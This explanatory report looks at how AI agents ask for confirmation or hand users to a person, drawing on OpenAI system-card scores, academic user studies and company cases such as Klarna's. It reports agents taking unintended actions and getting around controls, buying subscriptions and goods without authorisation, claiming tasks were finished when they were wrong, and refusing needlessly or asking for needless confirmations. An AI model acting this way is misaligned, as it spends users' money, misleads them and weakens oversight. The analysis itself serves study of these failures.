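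### Whether the rules have loosened

The table covers the OpenAI and Anthropic products whose rules are detailed enough to compare.

| Product | Date | Actions needing confirmation | Takeover | Watch mode | What can be switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Final step of purchases, emails, deletions and similar actions | Logins, payment details, CAPTCHAs | Email and financial sites | No setting in the launch post |
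| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Purchases and other actions with real-world consequences | Logins | Some critical tasks, such as sending emails | No setting for confirmations in the launch post; employers could disable the agent |
| Agents built on GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | High-risk actions under OpenAI's policy, plus any the developer adds | Advised for the last step of a password change and for security barriers | Up to the developer | The developer sets its own policy beneath OpenAI's |
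| Codex on a Mac | May 2026 | Each new program; sometimes sensitive actions | Administrator logins and security prompts; otherwise whenever the user wants | None; it can run with the screen locked | Prompts for programs that the user always allows |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | August 2026, when sign-in arrived | New websites; payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse | When the agent is stuck or the user asks; a secure form for logins | None | Prompts for new websites |
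| Claude in Chrome | 2026 | Every action in manual mode; purchases in automatic mode | In the older panel, users had to make purchases and create accounts themselves | None listed, but some sites need approval for every action | Most prompts in automatic mode; "Skip all approvals" goes further |

OpenAI's rule for purchases has hardly changed. In January 2025, Operator was supposed to ask before placing an order, and the cloud browser is now supposed to ask before making a payment. OpenAI's documents offer little evidence that more capable models are bringing a quick end to the checkout prompt.

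The requirement that the user be present has loosened the most. OpenAI built Operator to stop on email and financial sites when the user looked away, but it built the cloud browser to keep going without the user. The user still has to answer certain questions but no longer has to watch the agent between them. Operator's mistakes in OpenAI's first tests included removing email labels in bulk, which a person watching the screen could catch but a prompt before payments would not.

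Agents are also now allowed to do several tasks they once had to refuse. Claude can make purchases with a confirmation, and ChatGPT's cloud browser can work on sites that need a login. The rules on bank transfers are less clear. Operator and ChatGPT agent refused them, but in its developer guide OpenAI says only that an agent should confirm financial transactions. Read literally, that allows a developer's agent to send a transfer once the user approves. However, OpenAI may still restrict transfers through its platform-wide policy, and it warns that the cloud browser may refuse some actions.

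Other rules have become stricter. The cloud browser now asks by default before visiting a new website, a prompt that OpenAI's launch post for Operator doesn't mention. The advice to confirm before typing personal information, the phishing check before logins and the limits that employers can set are also new. A cautious user of the cloud browser may therefore see more prompts than an Operator user did, even though she supervises less. More of these prompts come at the start, when she decides where the agent may go but can't yet see what it will do there.

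The larger change is in who sets the rules. In January 2025, OpenAI set nearly all of Operator's rules itself. By the autumn of 2026, developers could write their own confirmation policies, employers could restrict their staff, and users could choose among modes ranging from approving each action to approving none. Most default settings are still cautious, so whether people have become less involved depends on how many users change them. If users of browser agents choose automatic approval more often as they gain experience, as Claude Code users seem to, supervision could fall a long way without further changes to the rules. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many of these users have turned off confirmation prompts.

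## Tests of whether agents ask or hand over when they should

Even with every confirmation prompt switched on, an agent won't ask the user first if it doesn't recognise an action as risky. Usage logs miss these cases, so developers and researchers decide in advance where an agent should stop in a task, then count how often it does.

### Recall and precision

Confirmation recall has a counterpart, precision, which measures how many of the prompts that appeared were necessary:

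recall = necessary confirmations the agent asked for ÷ all necessary confirmations

precision = necessary confirmations the agent asked for ÷ all confirmations it asked for

Suppose a browser agent takes 1,050 actions in a test, and 50 of them, such as payments and deletions, need a confirmation. The agent asks before 46 of the 50, so its recall is 92%. It also asks before 50 of the 1,000 harmless actions, such as opening a product page. Only 46 of its 96 prompts are needed, so its precision is 48%, even though it interrupts the user on only 5% of the harmless actions.

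Recall does not count needless prompts, so the same agent would still have a recall of 92% if it had asked before all 1,000 harmless actions. An agent that asks before one payment and then deletes a mailbox without asking has a precision of 100%, because precision does not count missing prompts. OpenAI published only recall for Operator, so readers cannot tell how often it asked needlessly.

### Checking Operator's figures

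OpenAI measured Operator's recall by giving the finished model 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If each task contained one such case, Operator went ahead without asking in about 49 tasks. OpenAI didn't break the result down by category, so the misses may have been concentrated in a few kinds of action.

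That score is one way to check OpenAI's estimate that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks and the user then notices what is wrong. If confirmations did all the work,

risk reduction = recall × share of displayed mistakes that the user catches

With a risk reduction of 90% and a recall of 92%, users would have to catch 0.90 ÷ 0.92, or about 98%, of the mistakes in the prompts they saw. That is a lot to expect from someone approving an order of thirty groceries. Other safeguards may have helped, but even if refusals and watch mode had already removed 30% of the risk, users would still have to catch 93% of those mistakes.

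OpenAI may have assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked to confirm. The reduction would then equal the recall of 92%, which rounds to "approximately 90%", and would be the most that confirmations could achieve. If users caught only half of these mistakes, the reduction would be 46%.

A recall of 92% also leaves frequent gaps over a longer job. If misses are independent of each other, the chance that an agent skips at least one confirmation in ten risky actions is

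1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

At a recall of 99%, the chance of at least one missed prompt in ten risky actions would be about 10% if misses were independent. They probably aren't, because an agent that fails to recognise one kind of action as risky is likely to fail on it again. Someone who uses the agent for ten similar jobs might then see every prompt or none of them. The average number of misses would be the same, but a few users would have most of them.

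A missing prompt does harm only if the agent has also made a mistake. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks, as Operator's model did in OpenAI's test without safeguards, and is as likely to skip the prompt on those tasks as on any others. If users catch every mistake they see, about 0.4% of tasks go badly wrong. If they catch half, 2.7% do, and raising the agent's recall to 100% would lower that only to 2.5%. At Operator's level of recall, the user's attention matters far more than further improvement in the agent's score. The 5% is a rough estimate, since five errors in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

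### Confirmation scores since Operator

After moving Operator to a model based on o3 in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reran the same test and reported 94%, with confirmations for every financial transaction. This is the only clean comparison between two generations of the product, but without a precision figure it can't show whether the newer model judged risk better or just asked more often.

Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a confirmation recall of 91.0% for the agent that absorbed Operator. OpenAI also scored three kinds of critical action separately, and these higher scores are easy to mistake for the agent's overall recall. The agent asked before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of permission changes (such as changing who can open a shared document), and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

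The 91.0% doesn't mean that the agent was worse than Operator was in January, because OpenAI also lists new scores for the two Operator models, 90.8% for the older one and 92.1% for the o3 version, both lower than it first reported. The test or OpenAI's way of scoring it had probably changed. OpenAI adds that 91.0% is an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring mistakes. If half of them were, the true recall would be about 95.5%. Similar mistakes may have lowered the Operator scores, so the underestimate doesn't show that ChatGPT agent was better than its predecessor.

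OpenAI ran eight manual tests of whether the agent would type private data into the wrong form, a mistake that a payment prompt wouldn't catch, and the agent passed all of them. This is weak evidence, because an agent that failed in 30% of such situations would still pass all eight tests about 6% of the time. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. When it didn't refuse, a confirmation was one of the few remaining safeguards.

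In March 2026, OpenAI replaced the test again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the new version as improved and reports results for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) continue the series. The 2026 tables don't name the metric, so calling the scores recall is an assumption.

| Model | Published | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Overall or general score | Test |
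|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | Not given | Not given | 92% | Original |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 100% | Not given | 94% | Original |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% | Apparently revised |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 94% | New version |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% | New version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% | New version |

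The tests differ, so the overall scores can't show a trend from 2025 to 2026, but they hardly changed within 2026. GPT-5.2 also scored 94% on the new test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 91%, so OpenAI's general score has stayed between 91% and 94% through five releases. Some of the remaining 6% may again be scoring errors, or cases where it is debatable whether the agent needed to ask.

GPT-5.6 Sol's financial score fell from 100% to 98%, which would matter if the drop weren't due to chance, because a missing prompt does the most harm in payments. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, so 98% could mean one miss in 50 or about 20 in 1,000. Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, scored 100%, which makes a chance difference more likely. Even a perfect score, if rounded to 1.00, could include up to one miss in 200.

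The 2026 scores also cover less than Operator's did. Developers can now add to the confirmation policy, so a score measures only how well a model follows one set of written rules. A developer who writes a looser policy will get fewer prompts from the same model, and OpenAI's table doesn't cover that developer's product.

### Actions outside the test

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the model asks before the actions people care about most but worries that this result may not carry over to actions nobody thought to test. OpenAI's own results give this concern some support. In its coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user hadn't asked for, although it rarely did so. Its general confirmation score was only one point lower than GPT-5.5's. Coding differs from browsing, but an agent could ask before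 every payment a test covers and still take an unwanted action that the test doesn't cover.

A test of unintended actions would cover more of this risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in such tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. The developer website Tenten puts the rate of unintended behaviour at 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, or 4.3% and 1.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Tenten is a secondary source, so these numbers deserve some caution.

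If they are right, Sol scored 98% on financial confirmations but showed unintended behaviour in more than a fifth of cases in a different test, and a second AI model removed about four fifths of that behaviour without involving a person. Astra's result doesn't belong in the series of confirmation scores, because an agent can avoid an unauthorised purchase by asking, refusing or never attempting it.

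### Why OpenAI counts needless prompts as a fault

OpenAI also checks whether its models ask for unnecessary confirmation. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it had the model write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations, then automatically labelled the replies for kinds of deception. One of these was "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1.

An unnecessary question is probably called deception because a request for approval implies that something still needs deciding, though the word seems strong. If the user has already told the agent to fill in a form, and filling it in is harmless, "Shall I go ahead?" misleads her about why the work has stopped. The question can also make an agent look careful while it delays the task. Users who get too many needless prompts may also stop reading them. OpenAI presents fewer questions as an improvement and describes GPT-5.5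 as a model that asks for less guidance.

These checks used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so they don't provide the missing precision figure for browser agents. OpenAI has published the equivalent for refusals. On its standard test, the first Operator model avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. In a separate test of agent tasks, OpenAI reported that the o3 version cut needless refusals from 30% to 13%, while its refusals of harmful tasks stayed the same or rose. Together, these two results show that the model had become better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. Reporting both rates for confirmations would show whether an agent that asks less often also misses more cases where it should ask.

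### Subscriptions that nobody asked for

OpenAI tested its own agents against its own rules, whereas Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested what models do in software that has no confirmation step. They built a copy of the website of the Austrian newspaper *Tiroler Tageszeitung* and filled it with advertisements. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the site through Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model work through a whole task without pausing.

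In one task, the researchers asked the agent to look for any sweepstakes or contests on the site and sign up. The site offered a chance to win a holiday, but only with a paid digital subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. In the other three, Gemini didn't buy one because it failed to recognise the offer as a contest.

The prompt gave the agent invented card details to use if needed. The researchers added these because the models had often refused to continue at the payment step without them. Providing a card number arguably permits some spending, so the test probably overstates how readily a model would buy without any sign of permission. But the user hadn't mentioned a subscription, and a person running the same errand would probably have checked with her.

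In two other tasks, the agents could have subscribed to read an article behind a paywall, but none did. They reported the headline or found a free article instead. Nitu and colleagues conclude that the models spend money when the goal depends on it and otherwise look for a free alternative. This makes prompts at the payment step especially important, because an agent is most likely to spend unexpectedly when the user doesn't know that the goal costs money.

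A prompt would also have let the user choose the product. In the three tasks that left the choice open, Gemini picked the most expensive digital plan in 20 of its 27 purchases, while Claude picked the cheapest in 24 of 30. The researchers left Operator out of this part of the study because it pauses for confirmation at sensitive steps. It also refused to enter contests. All three models are now well over a year old, so the purchase rates are weak evidence about current models. But if a newer model made the same choice, software that never pauses would still not protect the user.

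### When an agent may buy without asking

In OpenAI's tests, a purchase always needs a confirmation. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked when people would want an agent to skip it. They wrote 270 shopping cases about clothes and hotel rooms, based on real customer reviews. Each shopper's starting case was as favourable as possible, with a returnable item that suited her taste, a description that answered her main concern, a normal price and no hurry. The researchers then changed one condition, or sometimes two, for example by making the sale final.

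Fifteen people played the shopper. For each case they saw, they chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, ask first or buy automatically. Even in the most favourable case, only 26 of the 63 answers were "buy automatically", while 33 were "ask first" and 4 were "not buy".

The researchers gave the same cases to 16 models and told them that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want to be contacted unless necessary. In cases where a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, the share in which the models bought the item ranged from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. The models asked first in 4% of cases, whereas people wanted to be asked in 50%.

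GPT-5.5 went ahead in 51% of the unauthorised cases, although OpenAI had scored it at 100% on confirming financial transactions. The two results are compatible because OpenAI gives the model a policy on when to ask, whereas Shimizu and colleagues told it to avoid asking. A high score in a system card therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model will ask in another company's product, where the instructions may discourage it.

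In the study, the wording of the user's instruction strongly affected whether models bought an item whose description left the shopper's concern unanswered. When told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, all 16 models almost always held back. When told to just buy the best match, some models still held back and others almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on such poor information, the model had itself recorded that the evidence was missing or contradictory.

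An explicit spending limit worked much better. Almost no model bought an item priced 20% above the shopper's stated maximum, including models that bought nearly everything below it. Unless the instructions were cautious, the models bought about as readily at 90% of the maximum as at 12%. The limit didn't make them more careful with larger sums, which supports the worry that advance authorisation depends on the user choosing the right limit.

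The researchers tried two remedies. The first gave the model a short list of the person's own rules, such as asking before any final sale. This cut unauthorised purchases for every model, by 35 percentage points on average, but the share of purchases that the models held back from when the person would have allowed them rose from 15% to 36%. The second remedy added a cheaper model that checked whether the product information answered the shopper's concern. It stopped all the purchases made on poor information and, with the most permissive instruction, needed 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. The check mostly just detected the gap that the researchers had put into the cases, so it would probably do worse on real product pages.

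The fifteen people also disagreed about when they wanted to be asked, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is a problem for any recall figure, because someone has to decide which confirmations were necessary. One shopper might let the agent buy returnable clothes automatically, while another would want to be asked first. OpenAI avoids the disagreement by scoring its models against a written policy, so its figures measure how well the models follow that policy and can't show whether users got the prompts they wanted.

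Shimizu and colleagues suggest learning each person's limits from their own answers. With 30 to 40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model correctly predicted about 79% of that person's other decisions on whether the agent could buy automatically. A model of one participant's choices about clothes did badly on the same person's choices about hotels, so a user might have to teach the agent again for each kind of purchase. The study had only fifteen participants, two of whom were authors. They judged invented situations with no money at stake, and the models read short descriptions and didn't operate a live shop.

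### Testing customer-service agents

In one conversation, a customer-service agent has to get the customer's agreement before changing her account and recognise when to hand her to an employee. *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, covers both. A language model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent can look up and change records in a test database.

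The agent works under written rules. Before it cancels an order, for example, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must transfer the customer to a human if, and only if, it can't handle the request with its tools, so an unnecessary handoff breaks the rules just as a missing one does. Agents built on GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop tasks, their chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. Current agents will do much better, but the eight-attempt result shows why one successful conversation isn't enough to establish that an agent follows the rules reliably.

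τ-bench's rules cover asking and handing over, but its main score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the correct state. An agent that issues the right refund without waiting for the customer's yes still leaves the database correct. So does an agent that tells a customer it can't help when it should have transferred her, because neither a refusal nor a transfer changes a record. The score therefore doesn't measure confirmation recall or handoff recall. Researchers could calculate both from the transcripts by checking whether a yes came before each change and whether each out-of-scope request led to a transfer.

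A successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), by Barres and colleagues, adds tasks in mobile phone technical support. The simulated customer must do some of the work herself, such as changing a setting on her phone, with the agent's guidance. The agent needs more from her than approval, so a count of confirmations would miss most of her involvement.

#### A bank's test of handoffs

*Helping Customers in Distress* measures handoff decisions directly. It describes a triage agent at the British bank NatWest that talks to customers who report suspicious transactions. The agent sorts cases into fraud, scams and disputes so that they reach the right team. A separate model detects reasons to end the automated chat, such as a customer wanting to stop or showing signs of vulnerability, and directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a specialist team's phone line.

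*Helping Customers in Distress* reports precision and recall both above 90%, but its tests used set phrases that should trigger a handoff. Real customers may be vulnerable without using any such phrase, so recall could be much lower in live use. The paper doesn't state the number of test messages.

Precision may not carry over to live use either, because it depends on the share of conversations that need a handoff. Suppose half of 1,000 test messages should lead to a handoff, and the model gets 90% of each half right. It makes 450 correct transfers and 50 needless ones, a precision of 90%. If only 50 of 1,000 live conversations need a handoff, the same model makes 45 correct transfers and 95 needless ones, and its precision drops to 32%. Most of the conversations transferred to the bank's staff would then be ones the agent could have handled. The paper doesn't give the share of test messages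 that needed a handoff, which a company would have to know to decide how many employees it needs.

The bank also tried using a language model instead of its human experts to judge whole conversations. The model agreed with the experts on 79% to 92% of judgments about things like factual accuracy and compliance, but on only about 60% of judgments about empathy and frustration, which isn't far above chance for yes-or-no judgments. Frustration was also the signal that came too late in Alibaba's experiment, so a company that relies on a model to check its handoffs may get the least reliable judgments about the customers who most need a person. The bank's researchers suggest that people may have to check emotionally difficult cases once the agent is in use.

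## What users and customers say and do

In a test of confirmation recall, an agent gets credit for showing a prompt, however the user responds. Users may read it, resent it or approve it without looking. Researchers have studied these reactions by having people work with browser agents, usually for two hours or less.

### Pausing for the user's choice

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when the user has a choice to make. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water from the American retailer Target. Several flavours share the lowest price, and an ordinary agent picks one without mentioning the others. Sighted users may spot the alternatives on the page, but people who use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, could easily miss them.

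Such choices came up often when four blind or low-vision people used an ordinary agent for a week. They made 576 requests that the agent could have carried out. It reported finishing 484, but only 189 of those were correct. In 182 others, it had made a choice the user had left open, such as the travel class or which of several equally cheap products to buy. The researchers interviewed each participant about six tasks and found that in 95% of such situations the participant hadn't known about the other options.

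Morae checks for these gaps at every step. Its language model generates questions, such as whether several options fit the request, and then answers them. If it finds a gap and has enough detail to describe the options, Morae pauses and shows a form. If it lacks the detail, it gathers more before showing the form.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then did nine tasks with each of three agents: Morae, OpenAI's Operator, and TaxyAI, the open-source agent that Morae extends. The tasks included putting the highest-rated beer in a Target basket and changing an event in Google Calendar.

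| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Awareness of results, from 1 to 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten users preferred Morae, although it took about 50% longer than Operator. They also completed more tasks with Morae, so the difference in time per completed task looks smaller. If the times are averages per attempted task, users spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae, 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI.

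The pauses can't fully explain Morae's advantage over Operator, because Morae also plays a sound for each action and confirms when a task is finished, whereas Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read. Sighted users might gain less. One participant was happy to let the agent work alone and wanted each user to be able to choose how often it pauses.

In a separate test without users, half of 256 tasks needed a pause. Morae paused at the right step in 70% of those, compared with 59% for Operator, and about 60% of each agent's pauses were correct. But on the tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 45% of the time and Operator 56%. An agent that looks harder for choices may do worse when there are none. Operator's 59% is compatible with OpenAI's 92%, which covered risky actions. Picking a flavour of water isn't risky, so a good confirmation policy could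 leave it to the agent.

### How many steps people take

In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of work people do when they can step in at any time. Their browser agent shows each proposed action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The researchers tested it on 27 tasks on practice websites.

When people worked with an agent running GPT-4o, they took 15% of the steps, and together they completed 95% of the tasks. The agent alone completed 48%, and people working alone completed 89%. With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, people took 47% of the steps, and the success rate fell to 81%. In this comparison, the better model cut people's share of the steps by about two thirds and improved the results. However, the people were three of the researchers, who knew exactly how the system worked.

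The share of steps where users intervene also understates the attention required. CowPilot treats silence as approval, so someone who lets 85% of the steps go ahead may still have watched every one.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the later study that sorted users into four groups, used the same agent with 20 people and 400 tasks. Its figures for the share of steps taken by humans are inconsistent. The totals give 35% (1,476 of 4,224 steps), while the per-task averages give about 16%. The share also varied widely between people, and the hands-off group never intervened.

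The researchers also built a version that asks for help only when it predicts that the user would want to step in. Sixteen people rated it 37% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original, but this is weak evidence because the groups were mostly different people. The most accurate prediction model was right on 85.3% of steps, no more often than a rule that never predicts an intervention. Users may simply have liked being asked less often.

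### Prompts that users want

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, asks for approval before actions that can't easily be undone. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether clicking a button does.

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), twelve people used the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. Six thought they shouldn't need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket because the risk was low. Several wanted prompts for payments, emails or subscriptions, and two preferred more prompts than necessary. The views on baskets and payments roughly match OpenAI's rules for Operator, which could fill a basket without asking but had to ask before ordering. Three people complained that the system made them approve a new plan after they had asked for the change themselves.

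Four participants wanted an option besides "approve" or "reject" so that they could say what to do instead. A prompt with only those two buttons lets users stop a mistake but not correct it. You can't tell from a log of approvals how many users would have preferred something else.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested how often an agent should stop for a check during a long task. Their method estimates the user's total time for each possible schedule. Roughly,

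expected time = checking + chance of an error × (finding it + redoing the work after it) + time for the remaining steps

Checking every step wastes time, but checking only at the end can mean searching a long record for the first mistake. In the shopping task, the researchers assumed that each step had an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance of getting through eight steps without a mistake is then 0.875⁸, or about 34%, so an early check is often worthwhile.

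Forty-eight people tried both approaches in a simulated environment. The scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. As agents make fewer mistakes, the best schedule will contain fewer checks, even if users care just as much about accuracy.

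Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as adding groceries to a basket, although the simulated agent often failed at them. Users' opinions are a reasonable guide to which mistakes would upset them, but a poorer guide to where mistakes will happen.

### Whether people notice mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at mistakes made with Magentic-UI. Its first study quotes the same participants doing the same tasks as the Magentic-UI paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Users and the agent together failed at the pizza order in one of nine attempts, at listing tuna recipes in five of ten, and at working out the savings from an aquarium pass in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find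 one. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The researchers then designed an interface that lists what the task required and what the agent assumed, with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve other employees of a large technology firm used both the old and the new interface to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy barely changed, at 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one.

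The published averages also show that participants accepted the wrong answer in 11 of 24 judgments of wrong answers with each interface. The new interface therefore did not help them catch more errors overall, and its small gain in accuracy came from participants no longer rejecting two correct answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, so a clearer explanation can make a mistake more convincing.

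If users also caught only 54% of the mistakes in confirmation prompts, Operator's confirmations would cut the risk by about half, not by the 90% that OpenAI estimated. But 24 judgments are too few to give a precise rate, and the researchers chose questions that were hard to check from one screenshot. Some mistakes in confirmation prompts, such as a wrong delivery address, are easier to spot than a wrong assumption about ticket prices.

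### Why experiments understate habituation

Habituation means people respond less to a notification after seeing it often. It had little chance to develop in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, because sessions lasted about 15 minutes and six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, so paying attention was nearly always useful. Even under the researchers' own assumptions about accuracy, about a third of tasks would have been free of mistakes.

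Suppose a household approves two grocery orders a week and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. A wrong order would appear about once a year, after roughly a hundred correct ones. By then the user may be approving orders without reading them, and a one-hour experiment can't show whether she is.

Participants knew that the researchers wanted them to look for mistakes. Those in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and some repeated the agent's work. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The share of mistakes caught under these conditions is probably close to the best that such users would manage.

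Computer security research gives more direct evidence of habit. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies find that people dismiss security and privacy notifications more often than they should. Some researchers blame habituation, while others think people misunderstand the warnings. Participants in *SusBench* (2025) described dismissing manipulative web page elements by reflex after a glance.

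Confirmation prompts could hold users' attention better than these warnings because they concern a task the user has just requested, or worse because approving is the quickest way to get the task done. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, concludes that longer tests in everyday use are needed to find out whether attention lasts. Developers of browser agents could test this with their own logs by measuring how users' response times and rejection rates change with experience.

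### What customers want

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, both consumers and business buyers, in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% said it is essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a way to reach a human agent. Half said that generative AI makes their interactions with companies easier. A customer can like using AI to track a parcel and still want a person when the parcel goes missing.

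Gartner asked people who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, and the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. Easy access to staff might therefore increase the use of AI, although survey answers don't prove what people would do. Gartner also reports that customers who go through several failed AI interactions before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again.

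Gartner sells advice to managers of service departments, and its announcement promotes a conference for them, so it benefits from a finding that companies must design their AI service carefully. The announcement doesn't include the wording of the question, which matters because most people will call an option "essential" if nobody mentions its drawbacks. Still, 87% is so high that a majority would probably have given the same answer to a more neutral question.

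### Too many pauses, or no way through

Browser users who get too many prompts can often reduce them, for example by permanently allowing a website. The confirmation rate then falls because they chose to see fewer prompts, though they may regret it later. Customers can't change a company's escalation rules, so a fall in the handoff rate may reflect the company's wishes rather than theirs. In Alibaba's experiment, customers gave low ratings to chats that never reached a person.

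Gartner's 87% measures how many people want the option of a handoff, so it can't be turned into a handoff rate. Many of them may never use the option, and others may accept a transfer they don't need, as Intercom has found with Fin.

Customers' preferences also can't predict which problems will reach the company. In a Gartner survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot in their most recent service interaction. Suppose 100 customers have a problem, and a company's agent resolves 60 easy cases and hands 40 hard ones to staff. If ChatGPT answers 30 of the easy cases first, the company receives 70 conversations and still hands over 40. Its handoff rate rises from 40% to 57%, although its staff handle the same cases and no customer has changed their mind about talking to a person.

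## Company reversals and legal rights to reach a person

Some companies that moved customer service to AI have publicly gone back to hiring people, and some governments now require companies to let customers reach a person. The best-known reversal is by Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments.

### Klarna

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna claimed that these were two-thirds of its customer-service chats, that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. OpenAI repeats these claims in a customer story. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by about $40 million.

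The two-thirds figure is the share of chats that the assistant took part in. Klarna didn't say how many of those the assistant passed on to staff, so the figure is closer to what Intercom calls an involvement rate than to an automation rate. If the assistant resolved 60% of the chats it took part in, for example, its automation rate would be 40%. The tech writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant that year and found that it recited documentation and soon passed him to human support. According to Fortune (2025), he called it basically a filter in front of the support team.

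The comparison with 700 agents is also hard to interpret. It works out at about 3,300 conversations per agent per month, or nearly 160 per working day. An agent handling one chat at a time would have about three minutes for each. Klarna's number may be accurate, since human agents often handle several chats at once, but it could also be explained by many conversations being short or ending in a transfer.

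In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Siemiatkowski now wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna had taken on only two freelance agents, in a pilot that let them choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden.

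Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks. March (2025) reported on 20 May, in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, that Klarna was not retreating from AI. Davis (2025), in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*, reported that in June Siemiatkowski presented human service as something for VIPs and told a London audience that "two things can be true at the same time". That November, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 22% more than it had claimed in early 2024.

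Klarna had about 3,000 employees by early 2026, down from around 7,000 in 2022, and Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November 2026, the company announced a different kind of agent, which shops, makes bookings and drafts emails for the user to approve. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* says it is available only to a small group of early users. The Paypers' *Adyen adds Klarna to AI agent checkout* reports that shoppers will confirm each purchase when another company's agent pays with Klarna. Neither announcement includes a handoff rate for customer support.

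Klarna's public statements changed a great deal in May 2025, then partly changed back within a month. Its staffing is harder to follow because it outsources its support agents. The number of employees has more than halved, but most of the people who answer its customers were probably never in that number. Klarna has never published its handoff rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed. Orosz reached human support easily in 2024, so the 2025 promise doesn't seem to have restored access that customers had lost. The increase from 700 to 853 suggests that the assistant took on more work after the supposed reversal, though Klarna's customer numbers may also have grown.

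### Other companies that changed course

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot for phone calls. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong, apologised, and let the affected employees keep their jobs.

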